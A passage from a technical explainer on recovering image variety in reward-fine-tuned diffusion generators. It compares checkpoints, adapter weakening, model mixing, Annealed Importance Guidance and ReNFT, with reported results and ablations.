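Diversity methods are still useful despite this objection. Twenty different glossy cups are better than twenty copies of one, and near-copies are a serious failure in themselves. A developer could also measure difference on the feature that the audit identified, such as saturation or gloss, so that a matt cup is rewarded among glossy ones. The developer would need to turn this rule off when the prompt specifies the finish, or it would reward a matt cup when the user asked for a shiny one. The rule would also need to allow rewards for a flat image with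 a slightly below-average score, which GARDO's current rule doesn't.

Correcting the reward first would avoid that last difficulty. If a flat poster and a glossy cup of equal quality get the same score, a diversity method can favour whichever is rarer without lowering the score. A direct test would be to train one generator on HPSv2.1 and another on a corrected version, both with the same diversity method, and compare the share of flat images each produces when the prompt doesn't specify a finish.

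## Recovering variety after training

A fine-tuned generator may score well but make nearly the same picture from every random seed. Retraining it with a corrected reward would take a lot of compute, but the developer usually still has the base model and can use it to restore some of the lost variety.

| Option | Extra training | Cost of each image | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | None | Unchanged | Later reward gains |
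| Weaker adapter | None | Unchanged | Part of everything the training taught |
| Fixed mix of both models | None | About double | Part of everything the training taught |
| Annealed Importance Guidance | None | About double | Gains in layout and counting |
| ReNFT | 50 steps | Unchanged | Some reward, and looks the reward model strongly dislikes |

### Undoing part of the training

The simplest option is to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run. However, a checkpoint early enough to still produce varied images may have learned little. In Passaro and colleagues' GenEval run, most of the loss of diversity came within the first 30 steps.

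Many developers leave the base model's weights W₀ frozen and train a small *adapter*, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product they add to each layer. They can then weaken the adapter with a single number α:

W = W₀ + α · BA

Multiplying the adapter's weights by a factor α gives the fully trained generator at α = 1 and the base model at α = 0. Clark and colleagues used α = 0.75 for their largest DRaFT run. When they trained on HPSv2 and measured how well the gains carried over to PickScore, reducing α worked better than using an earlier checkpoint or a KL penalty.

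That test didn't measure variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) did, and found that weakening the adapter tended to beat a KL penalty when PickScore was the reward, but that the KL penalty tended to do better with HPSv2.

### Mixing the two models while generating

A developer can also run both models at every denoising step and average their predictions:

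v_mix = (1 − w) · v_base + w · v_trained

In theory, this imitates a stronger KL penalty. If training reached its optimum, the trained model's distribution is proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β), and mixing gives

π_ref^(1−w) · [π_ref · exp(R/β)]^w = π_ref · exp(w · R/β)

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/w. In the earlier example, a 0.02 bonus for gloss at β = 0.005 multiplied the odds of a glossy cup by 55. Mixing at w = 0.5 reduces that to 7.4. Like the penalty, it weakens the effect of real quality just as much.

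Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeRaDiff* on SDXL models they had trained at six penalty strengths, using about 336 GPU-hours per model. For w between 0 and 1, the mix matched the average PickScore of the separately trained models to within 0.0004 on average. *Diffusion Blend* (2025) reports a similarly close match for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward. Manujith and colleagues also applied w = 0.25 to an over-optimised model trained at β = 500 to imitate β = 2,000. In their examples, the mix recovered the detail and style of the model trained at β = 2,000. Individual pictures can still differ when the scores agree, because mixing each step only approximates mixing the distributions of finished images.

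Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, note that the theory doesn't strictly hold for GRPO, because its optimum has a different form. Mixing still gave them a smooth trade-off on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with GRPO to write legible text.

| Weight of the trained model | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
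|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 5.20 |

At 0.6, the mix kept 86% of the accuracy gain and recovered a quarter of the lost aesthetic score. Neither score measures how much within-prompt diversity was recovered.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

Jena and colleagues change the weights during sampling. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), starts with the base model and gradually hands over to the trained one. The base model's weight is

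γ(t) = 1 − ((T − t)/T)^p

where t falls from T (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). With p = 2, the setting in their user study, the base model has 100% of the weight at the start, 75% halfway through, 44% after three quarters of the steps and none at the end.

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) relies on the base model in the early sampling steps and shifts to the fine-tuned model in the later ones. The early steps largely decide pose and composition, which vary more in the base model, and the later steps fill in detail. Jena and colleagues tested AIG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, which they fine-tuned using DRaFT with PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward. AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than a KL penalty or a weaker adapter, although its lead was smaller with HPSv2. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants favoured AIG over ordinary DRaFT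 for both diversity and quality, with no loss in prompt match.

AIG assumes that a high-scoring picture lies close to whatever the base model has started to draw. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that this is more plausible for style than for counting or placing objects. If the base model has already laid out two dogs, the later steps are unlikely to add a third. A generator trained to count could therefore lose much of that skill under AIG.

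AIG may also leave the unwanted finish in place, because the trained model controls the steps that refine texture and colour. Jena and colleagues saw a sign of this after reward training had made images more cartoon-like, even for prompts that asked for photos. On those prompts, AIG kept more of the trained style than a weaker adapter did and matched the prompt slightly less well.

### How ReNFT repairs a generator

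Bao and colleagues restored variety by updating the model's weights, so image generation needs only one model and runs at normal speed. They started from two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that had collapsed during training with DiffusionNFT, one on PickScore and the other on GenEval.

ReNFT first runs the generator with an empty prompt to see what it produces by default. The base model's images showed unrelated subjects, scenes and styles. After PickScore training, they were mostly warm-toned, highly detailed portraits of women, which fits the earlier audits in which PickScore favoured attractive faces and slightly favoured images of women. After GenEval training, they were mostly single full-length figures on plain backgrounds. Comparing empty-prompt images from the same seeds before and after training takes little compute, so any developer can do it, but it can miss a look that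 appears only under certain prompts.

The program then chooses prompts unlike this built-in look. It generates 24 images with an empty prompt and uses SigLIP2, a network that compares text with images, to measure their average similarity to each of 1,000 candidate prompts. It keeps the prompts with the lowest similarity. If the built-in look is a warm portrait, it will stand out more when the prompt is for a street map than when it is for a princess.

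For each chosen prompt, the program makes two images from the same starting noise, by two routes of 36 steps:

- Route A repeats one step of the base model followed by two steps of the trained model.
- Route B repeats two ordinary steps of the trained model followed by one step of the trained model with an empty prompt.

Route A can produce pictures that the trained model now rarely makes, while route B strengthens the built-in look. Both routes stay close to the trained model, which runs two thirds of the steps.

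The original reward model scores both images, and the program normally reinforces the higher-scoring one. It adds noise to that image and trains the network to predict the way back. For the other image, it trains a mirrored prediction instead:

v_mirror = 2 · v_old − v

Here v is the network's current prediction and v_old is the prediction from a slightly older copy of the network. If the older copy predicts 5 and the target for the rejected image is 6, the mirrored prediction matches the target when v is 4. Training therefore moves the network away from the rejected image.

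### What fifty steps recovered

The next table compares ReNFT with continued DiffusionNFT training. Both runs branched from the same checkpoint and had the same 50 remaining steps.

| Generator | PickScore | DreamSim diversity | GenEval | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.73 | 0.242 | 0.654 | 0.339 |
| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 0.946 | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 | 0.937 | 0.231 |

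ReNFT kept 98.9% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore and 99.0% of its GenEval score, and its diversity was 58.8% and 55.0% higher, respectively. The base model already has 92% of DiffusionNFT's PickScore, so the 98.9% overstates how much of the gain from training ReNFT kept. ReNFT kept 86% of the PickScore gain over the base model and recovered 57% of the lost diversity. For GenEval, it kept 97% of the gain and recovered 43% of the lost diversity. These shares are approximate because the base model's images used stronger guidance.

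Two other diversity measures also rose, and three held-out quality scores fell slightly. With the same repair settings, the method raised diversity by 33% and 35% on two versions of a newer generator, FLUX.2-klein. Bao and colleagues report no human ratings.

They also don't compare ReNFT with a weaker adapter, a fixed mix or AIG. A developer could set each of these to reach the same PickScore of 23.26 and measure DreamSim diversity. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the extra training recovers more variety than methods that don't need it.

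In the ablations, which all used PickScore as the reward, replacing the chosen prompts with random ones left the reward almost unchanged, but diversity rose only briefly and then fell below its starting level. This is the clearest evidence for the empty-prompt check, since choosing the prompts improved diversity with almost no loss of reward.

| Change to ReNFT | Effect |
|---|---|
| 500 candidate prompts instead of 1,000 | Slightly more reward, less diversity |
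| 2,000 or 3,000 candidate prompts | Almost no difference |
| Two-step routes, so half the steps are base or empty-prompt steps | Reward collapses; diversity rises because images are broken |
| Longer repeating patterns | Behaves more like continued DiffusionNFT |
| Older copy of the network updated more slowly | Reward rises slightly, diversity barely recovers |
| No older copy | Highest diversity in that comparison, lowest reward |
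| Images made in 12 steps instead of 36 | More diversity, much less reward |

Most of these changes simply trade reward for diversity, so the published settings are one reasonable compromise among several.

### Why a biased reward can still rank the pairs

PickScore can still rank the pairs used in the repair, even though training on it caused the collapse, because they are easier to compare than the near-identical images of a collapsed generator. Route B forces the built-in look onto a prompt that it doesn't suit, which can spoil the picture enough that even a biased reward model scores it lower. At the start of the repair, route A's image scored higher in 84% of the pairs.

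Route A's win rate fell below half at around step 20. Bao and colleagues continued the repair to step 100, and the win rate stayed between 32% and 42% after step 50. They interpret this as reward hacking starting again.

To limit the damage, the program reverses the result in the pairs that route B won by the smallest margins if fewer than half of the reinforced images come from route A. After step 50, it had to reverse PickScore's choice in at least 8% to 18% of pairs. Even so, diversity peaked near step 35 and then slipped, and Bao and colleagues stop at step 50. PickScore therefore seems useful only early in the repair, after which much of the correction comes from a fixed rule. They haven't tested how sensitive the results are to the 50% threshold.

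GenEval checks only the requested objects, so it often gives both images the same score. The program splits these ties almost evenly, with slightly more going to route A, and doesn't use the guard. Varied backgrounds lower the reward only slightly here, which may be why diversity hadn't peaked by step 50.

The guard also determines which looks can return. Suppose route A's flat poster loses to a glossy cup by 0.02, and route A's image in another pair loses by 0.001. The guard reverses the narrower loss first, so the poster may stay rejected. ReNFT is therefore likely to restore looks with slightly lower reward scores more readily than looks with much lower ones. In a FLUX.2-klein example consistent with this, both DiffusionNFT and ReNFT settled on pineapple heads with human-like bodies for a prompt about a pineapple character, which Bao and colleagues attribute to PickScore's bias towards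 human-like subjects.

### Did the training delete the missing looks?

Bao and colleagues argue that collapse suppresses looks without deleting them. This is true of their experiments in one simple sense, because they trained only an adapter and left the base model's weights unchanged. Switching the adapter off brings every look back.

It is harder to tell whether the collapsed generator itself still contains those looks. Route A uses the base model for a third of its steps, so the repair could be teaching the looks again. The best evidence that they were suppressed rather than lost comes from images made with the same noise. When the base model's empty-prompt image had a blue background, the collapsed and repaired generators' images often did too. So some of the base model's response to the noise survived the collapse, although Bao and colleagues judged this by eye.

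A stricter test would be to repair a generator without any base-model steps. The result would matter most to a developer who changed all of the generator's weights and kept no copy of the original, because weakening the adapter, mixing, AIG and ReNFT all need the base model. None of these methods can add a look that the base model never had.
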